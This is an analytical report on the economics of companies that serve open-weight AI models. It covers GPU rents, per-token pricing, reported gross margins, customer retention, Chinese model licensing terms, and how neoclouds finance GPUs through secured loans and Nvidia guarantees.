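A host can pay more rent per watt without raising its cost per token if new chips produce enough additional tokens from the same power. If a new chip produces 2.2 times as many, the host can pay $20 per watt instead of $9 and keep its 40% margin at the same token price. At $25 per watt, the chip would have to produce 2.8 times as many.

This defence is sound for a host replacing H100s. It is weaker for the host in Tunguz's model, which already has GB300s, because its $23.08 figure includes their performance. To improve on that figure, the host would need an even newer chip or better software for its GB300s.

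Better software can get much more output from the same GPUs. Sacra lists Together AI's own improvements, including up to 3.6 times the output on AI agent tasks and a decoding system that runs 1.5 times as fast. But "up to" figures come from the tasks that suit a method best, and a host can't multiply them together to get its overall gain.

If every host gets the same improvement, competition may also push them to pass the savings on to customers. This happens more slowly when GPUs are scarce, because a host with no spare GPUs gains nothing by cutting its price.

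A host can also cover a higher rent by charging more. At a rent of $20 per watt and 65% utilization, the host in the model must raise its token prices by a third to cover the rent, and by 122% to get back to a 40% margin. The larger increase would bring the bill for the application that buys the tokens to $33 per watt. The application collects only $25 per watt from its own customers, so it would have to raise its prices too or use fewer tokens.

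Fireworks' public figures give a rough idea of what hosts collect per token. According to Bordeaux, Fireworks said in July 2026 that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day and had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue. That is about 7 cents per million tokens. In November 2025 it was processing about 10 trillion tokens a day. Its annualized revenue was about $250 million in late October and $305 million at the end of the year, which gives 7 to 8 cents per million.

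Between November and July, Fireworks grew by selling about four times as many tokens at much the same average price. That average covers both small custom models and large general ones, and some of the revenue comes from GPUs billed by the hour, so individual prices may have changed. There is no sign that customers were paying more per token to cover higher rents up to July, though prices may have risen since.

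At an average price of seven cents per million tokens, a host must process about 56 million tokens per GPU every hour, or nearly 16,000 a second, to collect the $3.94 per GPU-hour ($15 per watt) in Tunguz's model. Yuan and Long's 96-GPU cluster generates only 2,787 output tokens a second per GPU. Fireworks presumably counts input tokens as well as output tokens, and most of the input may come from the cache at little cost. A host whose customers send long, repetitive prompts can make money even at a very low average price.

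A host with a cheap lease that allows subletting might earn more by renting out its GPUs than by selling tokens. The host in Tunguz's model makes $3.94 an hour by selling tokens, while Together AI's list price for renting out a B200, an older chip than the GB300, is $4.00 to $5.50 an hour, according to Sacra. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites GPU brokers who say some AI startups may have committed to more servers than they can use. A host with too many servers can recover its rent by subletting them while GPUs are scarce, but it can't count on doing so if demand falls.

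Owning the chips appears to cost less than renting them. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) estimates that a server with eight B300s costs $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. The paper's rate of $0.00633 per second for the server works out to about $2.85 per GPU-hour, a little over half the low-end price of a new GB300 contract. At that cost, the host in Tunguz's model would break even at 47% utilization. But the cost estimate assumes the server is worth running for five years, and it excludes any loan interest.

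### The margins that hosts report

There are few published margins, and the best-known ones are old. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared 2024 token prices with the cost of renting H100s at $2 an hour and found that hosts appeared to charge less than twice their GPU cost. Their gross margins were therefore probably below 50%.

DeepSeek itself reported a far higher number in a March 2025 overview of the system that served its V3 and R1 models. Over 24 hours, the system used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the servers would have cost $87,072. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, which would have brought in $562,027 if DeepSeek had charged R1's full price for all of them. DeepSeek called the result a "cost profit margin" of 545%, which is profit divided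 by cost. The usual measure, profit divided by revenue, gives 85%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because people used its website and app for free, it charged less for V3 than for R1, and it offered discounts at night. The calculation also left out the costs of staff and model development. It counted GPUs only while they were serving customers, since DeepSeek moved some of them to research when traffic fell at night. A host with no research to run would have to pay for those hours or find something else to sell in them.

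DeepSeek's disclosed costs are more useful than its 85% margin, because a margin at one date is a poor guide to what a host will earn a year later. The costs come to about 11 cents per million tokens, counting both input and output. Fireworks' average revenue in July 2026 was only 7 cents per million. The two companies serve different models to different customers, but a host with DeepSeek's early 2025 costs would lose money at Fireworks' average price.

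Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts Fireworks' gross margin at about 50% and says the company has told investors it is aiming for 60%. Bordeaux gives the same two numbers but dates them to July 2025, before GPU rents rose in 2026. They fit the low rents in Tunguz's model reasonably well but don't show Fireworks' margin at the higher rents.

At a 50% gross margin, Fireworks spends half its revenue on the direct cost of the service, nearly all of it GPUs. If the average rent it pays for GPUs rose by 50% and revenue per GPU stayed the same, the margin would fall to about 25%. To reach 60% at the higher rent, Fireworks would need about 88% more revenue from each GPU-hour, through some combination of higher prices, better software and busier GPUs.

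Sacra estimates Together AI's gross margin at about 45%. It gave the same figure in April 2024, when Together had annualized revenue of $44 million. Revenue has since passed $1 billion and the company has begun to run its own data centers, so the margin has probably changed. The estimate also covers the whole company, and token sales make up only 30 to 40% of its revenue. Most of the rest comes from renting out GPUs.

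Hosts can also calculate gross margin differently. One might count GPUs that serve free trials as a cost of the service, and another might count them as marketing. A difference of several percentage points between two hosts may come only from such accounting choices, and readers can't check this without published accounts.

### Growth against margin

Investors have argued about these businesses without good data on their margins. Renbarger and Weber reported in May that worries about margins were fading as revenue soared, though one sceptic complained that venture capitalists were "just doing a revenue multiple". Fireworks' July valuation of $17.5 billion was about 17.5 times its annualized revenue. That is 35 times gross profit if its gross margin is 50%, and 70 times if the margin has fallen to 25%.

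Sceptics argue that hosts pay for GPUs around the clock, compete with cloud companies and AI labs that don't lease computing in the same way, and sell such similar products that customers may switch for a better price. Optimists point to growth. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures told Renbarger and Weber that the hosts' revenue momentum was "hard to deny". Menlo joined Fireworks' funding round two months later. Geodesic's *Why We Invested in Together AI*, which also comes from an investor with a financial interest, cites revenue growth of more than six times in a year.

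Growth lowers a host's unit costs at first, because more traffic fills larger batches, evens out the peaks and makes it worthwhile to spread a mixture-of-experts model over a hundred GPUs. At $3.94 per GPU-hour, $1 billion of revenue would take about 29,000 GPUs, while Yuan and Long describe efficient clusters of 96 to 320. A host that large has probably gained most of the savings from scale on its popular models, though it may still be able to serve rarely used ones more efficiently. It also pays the current rent for each new block of GPUs.

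The case for better software is stronger, but it depends on how much better the software is. Vickery and Sarracino, who interviewed people in the industry, put the advantage of specialist hosts over free software at about 10% on unmodified models. If rivals cut prices until they only just cover their GPU costs, a host that gets 10% more tokens from the same GPU takes in $1.10 for every $1 of rent, a gross margin of 9%. It would need to produce twice as many tokens per GPU as its rivals to earn a 50% margin.

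The gap is wider on fine-tuned models, and Fireworks says 95% of its tokens come from models specialized on customers' data. That may be why it could earn around 50%, when a 10% lead would support much less. Customers also pay for reliability and for not having to find GPUs themselves, and a comparison of tokens per second doesn't measure either.

Nvidia has been catching up in at least one area. Vickery and Sarracino compare Nvidia's software for one important step in running a model with FlashAttention, a program associated with Together AI's chief scientist that speeds up the same step. On the H100, FlashAttention reached 60% of the chip's maximum speed and Nvidia's version reached 32%. On the newer Blackwell chips, the figures were 72% and 55%, but Nvidia soon adopted the same techniques and closed the gap.

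They expect AI systems that write this kind of code to erode the advantage further, and suggest that independent hosts may have 18 to 24 months before they lose it. A four- or five-year GPU contract signed today would last longer than that.

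## Will customers keep buying open models from independent hosts?

Traffic at the independent hosts is growing fast. Fireworks (2026) says it had passed 40 trillion tokens a day by July 2026, up from 15 trillion at its previous funding round. Bordeaux's figure for November 2025 was 10 trillion. If 15 trillion is right, Fireworks' average revenue per token has risen rather than held steady. The Next Web's *Fireworks raised $1.5bn on a bet that companies will build AI* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Fireworks handles more requests a day than Google or OpenAI report serving to developers, though it earns far less.

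These numbers cover only one host. They leave out consumer chat apps and companies that run open models on their own machines, so they don't show whether open models are gaining on closed ones overall. They are also little evidence of how long customers will stay. A host that signs a four-year GPU contract today needs customers to still be buying open models from it in 2030.

### The same model from many hosts

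Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. The same day, seven providers were selling it through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts. Most of them charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

A customer who buys through a router can change hosts with very little work. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* advises customers to keep the model, the router and their other tools independent so that they can swap in a new open model in minutes. That's good advice for customers, but following it also makes it easier for them to replace Together AI with another host.

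Marshall Choy, who works in the AI chip business, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Why AI inference must become a commodity* (2026) that falling prices will create a much larger market for inference, as they did for electricity and broadband. He may be right, but a larger market won't keep a host solvent if it has committed to renting GPUs at 2026 prices and token prices fall faster than its costs.

How easily customers can leave depends on what they buy. Nexithon Technologies describes pay-per-token service as easy to leave. Reserved capacity often comes with a minimum spend. Customers with dedicated deployments leave least often because moving requires a new integration project.

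The hosts' main defence is custom training. About 95% of the tokens Baseten serves come from models that customers have trained further, according to Podcast Digest, and Fireworks reports the same share. Rivals don't have these customised models, so they can't offer an identical product at a lower price. The customer has also built its tests, training data and monitoring around the host's tools.

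But the 95% is a share of tokens, and a few very large users could account for most of it. The figure also doesn't measure how hard the models are to move. Fireworks promises customers intelligence "they own and can keep improving". If customers can download their trained weights, moving to another host requires some engineering and testing but no retraining. A host could make it harder for customers to leave by refusing to release the weights, but it would lose one of its best arguments against the closed labs.

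Custom work also requires customers to trust the host with their data. Hackers broke into Fireworks' systems twice in October 2026 and took billing information, access credentials and datasets belonging to a limited number of customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Notion, which makes workplace software, had to tell some of its own customers that the breaches affected them. A customer that has handed over training data has more to lose from a breach than one that only sends prompts, and may leave whatever the host charges.

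### What a 400% retention rate measures

Baseten's reported 400% net dollar retention means that the customers it had a year ago now spend four times as much in total. Customers who left count as zero, but one fast-growing customer can offset many departures.

Suppose a host had ten customers a year ago, each paying $1 million. Seven have since left, two still pay $1 million each and one now pays $38 million. The group's spending has risen from $10 million to $40 million, so net dollar retention is 400%, even though most of the customers have left and one provides 95% of the money. Gross dollar retention would show the lost revenue because it ignores increases in spending, and here it is 30%. Srivastava quoted only the net figure for Baseten.

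He added that none of Baseten's top 30 customers had ever left. That rules out anything like this example if he meant the 30 largest customers of a year earlier, but it's true by definition if he meant the 30 largest today, since a customer that has left can't be on the list.

Revenue retention also depends on how well the customers' own products are selling. A coding assistant that gains four times as many users will buy roughly four times as many tokens, even if its maker is unhappy with the host. If the maker split its traffic evenly among three hosts throughout that growth, each would report about 400% retention for that customer, though the maker could still drop any of them. Retention also counts revenue before GPU rent, so it doesn't show whether the extra business is profitable.

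### Clouds, neoclouds and model developers

Companies that own GPUs have a reason to start serving models. Sacra describes bare GPU rental as a commodity business, while a managed service lets them also charge for reliability and speed.

Nebius has bought much of the expertise it needed. In May 2026 it agreed to acquire Eigen AI, which makes software for running models faster, to improve its Token Factory service (Nebius, 2026). The price was $643 million in cash and stock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius acquires AI model optimization startup Eigen AI for $643M* (2026). Nebius completed the deal on 10 June. Less than two weeks after announcing the deal, Nebius also hired the core team of Clarifai, another serving company, and licensed its technology without buying the whole company.

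The price paid for Eigen AI suggests that good serving software is valuable. The acquisition also means that a host's technical lead may last only until a neocloud buys one of its competitors.

A neocloud that serves models on its own GPUs doesn't pay another neocloud's markup, so it can charge less than an independent host and still make money. It has little reason to do so during the current shortage, because it can rent out the same GPUs at very high prices. In a glut, it would be better off selling tokens at any price that covered electricity and other running costs than leaving the chips idle. Independent hosts would then have to compete with those low prices while bound by long contracts that looked expensive relative to the market.

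Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a different advantage. Many businesses already keep their data, staff logins and audit records with one of these clouds, so adding a model there takes little effort, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Where Enterprise Inference Actually Runs* (2026). A specialist can often charge less because it supports fewer clouds and fewer sets of compliance rules, but a bank or hospital may still choose a large cloud for its security and audit tools.

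An independent host can compete with all of these rivals by offering a choice of suppliers. Baseten runs 90 clusters across 18 clouds and can move a customer's work if one supplier fails or runs out of GPUs. A customer of Nebius's Token Factory depends much more heavily on Nebius.

Hosts can also sell through larger companies. Equinix, which owns more than 280 data centers, plans to offer Together AI's serving software in them from early 2027. Together AI also has a multi-year, $240 million agreement with IBM for a dedicated GPU cluster on IBM's cloud. Deals like these can reach customers who would not sign up with a startup, but the partner may have the closer relationship with them.

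Independent hosts also compete with model developers such as Moonshot, which sell access to their own models. For now, Chinese developers need outside hosts because US export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that releasing the weights lets them use computing that other companies have paid for. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when demand for K3 surged, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. If Chinese developers get more chips, they will need outside hosts less.

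### Fireworks and Cursor

Cursor, the coding-assistant company, once supplied about half of Fireworks' revenue, according to The Next Web. Lin Qiao, Fireworks' chief executive, says the customer base is now broader. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, but that count doesn't measure how much of its revenue comes from the largest ones.

Cursor looked like the kind of customer that a host should be able to keep by offering custom training. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An employee cited in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) estimated that about three quarters of the training was Cursor's own. Cursor used Fireworks to train and serve the model, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison reproduces.

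Five months later, on 14 August, SpaceX, which has its own GPUs, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor says it will now have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs for building models. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* cites social media posts about a Cursor event, according to which the company's next model, Composer 3, would be trained from scratch with no Kimi base.

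Cursor's announcement doesn't mention Fireworks, and Cursor may still use it for some work. But SpaceX has little reason to pay a host's markup in the long run if it has enough GPUs of its own.

The damage to Fireworks would depend on how much of its revenue now comes from Cursor, which Fireworks doesn't publish. The table assumes $1 billion of annual revenue, Sacra's estimate of a 50% gross margin, and GPU costs that Fireworks can't cut.

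| Share of revenue lost | Revenue left | Gross profit left | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 million | $400 million | 44% |
| 25% | $750 million | $250 million | 33% |
| 50% | $500 million | $0 | 0% |

While GPUs are scarce, Fireworks could probably fill the empty capacity with other customers fairly quickly. The larger problem is that a host's largest customers, whose loss would hurt it most, are also the most able to leave. A company that spends $100 million a year on serving can hire engineers and rent GPUs directly, which a company that spends $100,000 can't do.

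The Cursor deal also produced an argument in the hosts' favour. On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed to cut them off 11 weeks later, on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. A developer can't switch off weights that a customer has downloaded, so a business that worries about losing a closed model has a reason to keep at least some of its work on open ones.

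### Where the open models come from

Hosts depend on other companies to keep publishing good open models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. In spring 2026, Tunguz found that the leading American open models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for the leading Chinese ones.

Open models can come fairly close to the best closed ones, at least with further training. Tunguz says Cursor's Composer 2, which started from a Chinese model, is nearly as good as the best models available and an eighth of the price.

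If American open models are still that much older, a US host that lost access to Chinese ones would probably have weaker models to offer. That might not matter to a call center whose custom model already works well enough, but it would matter much more to a coding company competing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some Chinese developers now want a share of what hosts earn. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under its K3 licence, a company that sells models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million of revenue in any 12 months. Interconnected says this covers almost every cloud platform that resells models. The requirement also applies to modified versions, so hosts can't avoid it through custom training. MiniMax, another developer whose models hosts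 commonly offer, requires written permission for any commercial use of M2.7 (MiniMax, 2026).

Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot has offered similar terms to other major customers. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* says smaller platforms have already signed revenue-sharing agreements, but treats the 30% as a negotiating position.

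Paying Moonshot 30% of revenue would use up most of a typical host's gross profit. In Tunguz's breakdown, the host receives $60 and pays $36 in GPU rent, which leaves $24. If it also paid Moonshot $18, it would have $6 left, a gross margin of 10%, before paying any staff.

The K3 licence also gives large customers a reason to stop using hosts. Sacra notes that companies don't need the separate agreement to run K3 internally or to build it into specific features of their own products. A software company with enough traffic to keep its own GPUs busy could therefore avoid both the host's markup and Moonshot's share.

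Signing a contract with Moonshot also creates a legal risk. When hosts only downloaded weights, it was unclear whether the US government could stop them. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who suggested that a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A revenue-sharing contract is plainly a business transaction, and the government can block those more easily, through sanctions or the Commerce Department's powers over deals with foreign adversaries.

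The US had no blanket ban on Chinese open models as of 28 July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). But the Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting Moonshot, as The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* reports. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That liability would be much harder for a small host to bear than for Microsoft.

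If a ban came, hosts could offer a different standard model within hours. Custom models would take longer to replace, because customers would have to retrain them on a new base model and test the results. Those customers might compare hosts again in the process.

The supply of open models could also shrink without government action, because developers can stop releasing their best weights. Alibaba has explored keeping its most advanced Qwen model exclusive to its own cloud, according to Interconnected. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and the company switched to open weights only after a poor response. Now that Kimi is well known, Moonshot has less reason to release its weights.

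## Who lends against GPUs and data centers, and on what terms?

A neocloud that wants to borrow billions of dollars for GPUs usually needs a tenant first. Lenders study the tenant's contract at least as closely as the chips, and they charge much less when the tenant is a company like Meta than when it is a startup, as most companies that serve open-weight models are.

### How a GPU-backed loan works

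In March 2026 CoreWeave arranged a loan of up to $8.5 billion. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, gives the main terms but doesn't name the customer. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the debt. The loan works like this:

1. The customer signs a contract that lasts at least as long as the loan, in this case until March 2032.
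2. CoreWeave forms a separate company, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, to hold the contract and the GPUs and to do the borrowing.
3. The lenders advance money in stages, until June 2027, as the company buys equipment. The company pays 0.5% a year on whatever it hasn't yet drawn.
4. The customer pays for its computing. Loans of this kind normally put operating costs first, then interest and principal, and let the parent take only what is left.
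5. If the payments stop, the lenders can take over. They have a claim on nearly all the company's assets and on all its shares, so they can take the whole company, contract included, instead of collecting servers one by one.

How much lenders advance depends on loan-to-value, the loan divided by the value of the collateral. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a separate company that buys Nvidia GPUs and leases them to xAI for five years. It has about $12.5 billion of debt and $7.5 billion of equity, so its loan-to-value is 62.5%. Before any repayment, the GPUs could lose 37.5% of their value and a sale would still repay the lenders in full.

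Amortization, the gradual repayment of principal, protects lenders as the chips age. Monthly repayments on the March loan start once the equipment is running and pay it off in full by the end of the term, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026). The filing gives a weighted average life of 3.14 years, so lenders get the average dollar of principal back in a little over three years, although the last payment isn't due for six.

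Covenants are promises the borrower must keep throughout the loan. CoreWeave's new company must keep its debt service coverage at or above 1.15, so for every $100 million of interest and principal due, it needs at least $115 million of cash after operating costs. Certain adverse events affecting a major contract also count as a default, so the lenders may be able to act before the borrower misses a payment.

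Lenders on the March loan have recourse to the parent, CoreWeave, meaning they can demand money from it, only in limited cases. These are mainly "bad acts", which usually means things like fraud or misuse of the borrower's money. Makhana Mornings adds that CoreWeave also guarantees installation and related work. If Meta simply stopped paying, most of the loss would fall on the separate company and its lenders, which helps protect a serving company that rents other GPUs from CoreWeave.

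### What lenders get if they take over

McNulty writes that a $5 billion debt deal of June 2025 explicitly allows lenders to take over Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered their money.

She doubts that they would want to. Roughly 9% of GPUs at this scale fail each year, according to an estimate based on Meta's records of training Llama 3. For Colossus, that would be about 50 failures a day. Some faulty chips don't crash but produce wrong answers. The engineers who know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable may leave when the owner defaults, and the cluster loses value without them.

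Lenders also have little information for valuing a cluster. Aircraft lenders can consult certified appraisers, a global registry and maintenance logs. For GPUs, McNulty found little more than a rental price index that started in 2024 and a startup building an exchange.

McNulty's argument is a good reason to expect lenders to keep the existing operator, or hire another neocloud, before they try to sell the chips, because a running cluster with paying tenants is worth more to them than used servers. But lenders would have no reason to keep a tenant paying well below market rent.

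### How much the customer's credit matters

CoreWeave borrowed again in May and August, on worse terms each time. The interest rates below are margins over SOFR, the US benchmark for overnight loans.

| | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum loan | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Interest above SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.50 points | 5.50 points |
| Guarantee from CoreWeave | Limited | Full | Full |
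| Minimum debt service coverage | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Customer contracts | Last as long as the loan | Last as long as the loan | About three years, for a five-year loan |

The May terms come from another CoreWeave filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. CoreWeave (2026) announced the August interest rate and contract length, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports the guarantee and coverage.

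The March loan has investment-grade ratings of A3 and A (low). The August loan is rated below investment grade, at Ba2 from Moody's and BB+ from Fitch. CoreWeave describes the customers behind the August loan only as leading AI, financial services and technology companies. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) says they are unrated or rated below investment grade.

The 3.25-point gap between the March and August loans costs $32.5 million a year on each $1 billion outstanding, but customer credit probably doesn't explain all of it. The May loan had the same guarantee and coverage requirement as the August loan, but its customer contracts lasted to the end of the loan, and it cost one point less. So perhaps one point of the gap compensates lenders for renewal risk, the chance that no one will rent the GPUs at a good price when the first contracts end. This split is rough because credit conditions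 also changed between the loans.

A tenant's contract can support a loan even if the tenant has a weak credit rating. In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed at 4 percentage points over SOFR to serve OpenAI, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*. McNulty puts some of CoreWeave's earlier GPU-backed deals at about 8.5 points over the benchmark. Lenders have since become much more comfortable with these loans, but they still want more protection when the tenant's credit is weak.

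### What this means for a young serving company

Suppose a neocloud buys 2,000 GPUs for a serving company at a total cost of $100 million and borrows 80% of the money. The table below shows how the loan terms affect the rent it needs to charge, assuming a benchmark rate of 4% and equal yearly payments. The last column leaves out power, space and staff.

| Tenant and loan | Yearly loan payment | Cash needed to meet the covenant | Per GPU-hour |
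|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade tenant: 6.25%, five years, coverage of 1.15 | $19.1 million | $22.0 million | $1.26 |
| Startup: 9.5%, five years, coverage of 1.35 | $20.8 million | $28.1 million | $1.61 |
| Startup: 9.5%, three years, coverage of 1.35 | $31.9 million | $43.1 million | $2.46 |

On a five-year loan, the startup's capacity costs 35 cents more per GPU-hour. About 11 cents of that comes from the higher interest rate and the rest from the larger cash cushion. The length of the loan matters far more, because the neocloud needs another 85 cents an hour if the startup will sign for only three years and the lenders want all their money back by then.

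This is why the August loan could help serving companies. Its lenders accepted three-year contracts as backing for a five-year loan, so they are relying partly on rent from customers who haven't signed yet. In the example, the startup's supplier would still owe $36 million on a five-year loan after three years, or 45% of the original amount. Whether new customers would pay enough to cover that depends on how well the chips hold their value.

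But CoreWeave had to guarantee that loan in full. The same guarantee from a smaller neocloud would be worth much less to a lender, so perhaps only the largest neoclouds can build for a startup on a three-year contract.

A serving company can also compensate for weak credit by making a large prepayment. In the earlier example of a $35,000 prepayment on a $50,000 GPU, the neocloud has only $15,000 left to finance. The serving company's shareholders have then put up most of the money that lenders would have provided if the customer were Meta, and on worse terms than lenders get. If the neocloud fails, its lenders have first claim on the GPUs, while the serving company would probably have only an unsecured claim for the computing it had paid for but not received.

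A stronger company can also back a cloud provider's lease so that the landlord can borrow. Google does this for Fluidstack, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). TensorWave, a cloud provider that runs only AMD chips, relies on AMD's credit for a $6.5 billion lease in Texas. As of late October, that building still had no construction financing, so even a chip maker's backing doesn't ensure that a project gets a loan.

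### Other ways to borrow

Neoclouds and their landlords also use several other kinds of debt, which give lenders different claims if something goes wrong.

| Type of finance | What the lender can claim | Main risk to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Unsecured high-yield bond | Whatever the company has left after secured lenders | The whole company does badly |
| Convertible note | The same, or shares if the price rises enough | The shares fall and the company can't repay |
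| Asset-backed security | Payments from a pool of leases or contracts | Many tenants stop paying at once |
| Property loan to a landlord | The building, its power connection and the rent | The tenant leaves, or the building opens late |
| Supplier credit | Usually the buyer's promise to pay | The buyer runs out of cash before the bill is due |

CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds at 9.75% in April 2026, according to a company filing. Converge Digest reports a fixed rate of about 5.9% on the March GPU loan. The bond buyers charged nearly 4 percentage points more because they have no claim on particular GPUs and no Meta contract set aside to repay them.

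That gap has since widened. In November, Dina reported that CoreWeave was planning another investment-grade loan at 7 to 7.5%, about half what its high-yield bonds were paying (*CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). Its finance chief said the parent company didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at those bond yields.

CoreWeave also raised about $4.2 billion from convertible notes in the third quarter. Investors usually accept less interest on a convertible because they can exchange it for stock if the share price rises. If it doesn't, the company has to repay the notes like any other debt.

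An asset-backed security spreads the lenders' risk over many contracts. The owner moves those contracts into a separate company, which sells bonds in layers and pays the safest layer first. This works best with many small, unrelated tenants, so a neocloud that rents most of its GPUs to a few AI companies can't spread the risk much.

Data center landlords can usually borrow for longer than GPU owners because a building and its power connection outlast several generations of chips. Feeley thinks GPU lenders wrongly give more weight to the servers than to the site. His point is sound if the lender can claim the site, but a neocloud often leases its space, and then the landlord's lenders have the claim on the building.

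Suppliers' payment terms also favour companies with strong credit. Nvidia's customers generally pay shortly after delivery, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). It has given some buyers 90 days to a year to pay, but only investment-grade ones. A startup that buys its own chips will probably need the cash right away.

A company that can't yet get a long-term loan may take a short-term bridge loan until it can. Second Order by TKN reports that Nebius took a $3.5 billion, 364-day loan from Citi, with an interest margin that rises every 90 days. Nebius has to repay or replace that loan within a year, regardless of how long its customer contracts run.

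### Banks, private credit funds and life insurers

Banks usually arrange the loans, keep part of them and sell the rest to other investors. MUFG and Morgan Stanley led CoreWeave's March loan, and Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan also took part. Blackstone's credit and insurance business was the anchor investor, according to Converge Digest.

Private credit funds lend money they have raised from pension funds, insurers and other investors. Apollo and Diameter lent to the company that leases GPUs to xAI. Banks also lend to these funds, so a bank can have money at stake in a data center without lending to it directly. Feeley, citing US regulators, puts banks' loan commitments to private credit funds at about $445 billion in mid-2025.

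Life insurers want long loans because they must make payments to customers over decades. Feeley calls them the main lenders in data center private placements, which are debt sold directly to a few large investors. But US insurance rules make risky loans expensive for them to hold.

The rules require insurers to hold capital of their own as a cushion against possible losses. By Feeley's figures, an insurer needs about $1 million of capital for each $100 million lent at a rating of A−, and $9.5 million at single-B. If its shareholders expect a 10% return, the extra $8.5 million costs $850,000 a year. To cover that, the insurer needs an interest rate about 0.85 percentage points higher on the single-B loan, before allowing for any higher risk of default. The March CoreWeave loan is in the A− class. The August loan is rated between A− and single-B, so its capital requirement also falls between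 the two.

A serving company's weak credit can therefore shut its supplier out of the largest pool of long-term money. More borrowers now have this problem. According to Feeley, high-yield debt made up 24% of data center bonds issued in 2025 and about 46% of those issued in 2026 by late October.

Feeley also quotes Musk, who wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue independent of AI data centers. Musk had an interest in saying so, because he was contrasting those companies with his own SpaceX, which he said had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. He also overstated the problem, since CoreWeave has little revenue outside AI data centers and was planning an investment-grade loan two weeks later. Lenders can rely on the tenant's independent revenue when the borrower has little, as they do with Meta, which can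 pay its GPU rent from advertising. A company that serves open-weight models has no such independent revenue to offer as a tenant, because its revenue comes from the same AI market as its supplier's.

### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia now backs many of its customers' projects with its own credit. Its filing for the quarter to July 2026 and its August statements describe several kinds of promise.

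| Promise | Maximum | When Nvidia would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of neoclouds' data center leases | $3.5 billion | If a neocloud defaults on its lease |
| Guarantees of OpenAI's leases in Ohio | $105 billion | After certain defaults by OpenAI |
| Agreements to rent from neoclouds | $36 billion | For capacity the neoclouds don't sell to others |
| Data center leases meant for third parties | $20 billion | If Nvidia can't pass the leases on |
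| Support for new financing platforms | 25% of a project | If equipment is later worth less than expected |

International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that the guarantees had grown further by November. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would remain selective about future financing.

In the Ohio deal, the developer SB Energy will build and own the data centers and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia will guarantee only defined parts of the rent and power payments. The guarantees take effect as each of nine phases opens, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return for the guarantees, the site will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively.

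The financing platforms Nvidia announced on 10 August are at an earlier stage. Nvidia has signed memorandums of understanding, but not yet final agreements, with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The aim is to raise more than $500 billion over time from outside investors. *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that an independent company could borrow to buy GPUs and repay the debt from an AI company's lease payments. *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion* (Babu and Binnie, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia had the option to back as much as $125 billion of the deals.

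Nvidia says the platforms are for "qualified" AI labs, enterprises and AI clouds. The platforms could ease the credit problem if they lend to neoclouds with startup customers, or directly to companies that serve models. But each investor will still judge the tenant's cash flow for itself, and Nvidia may support at most a quarter of a project.

### Is this circular finance?

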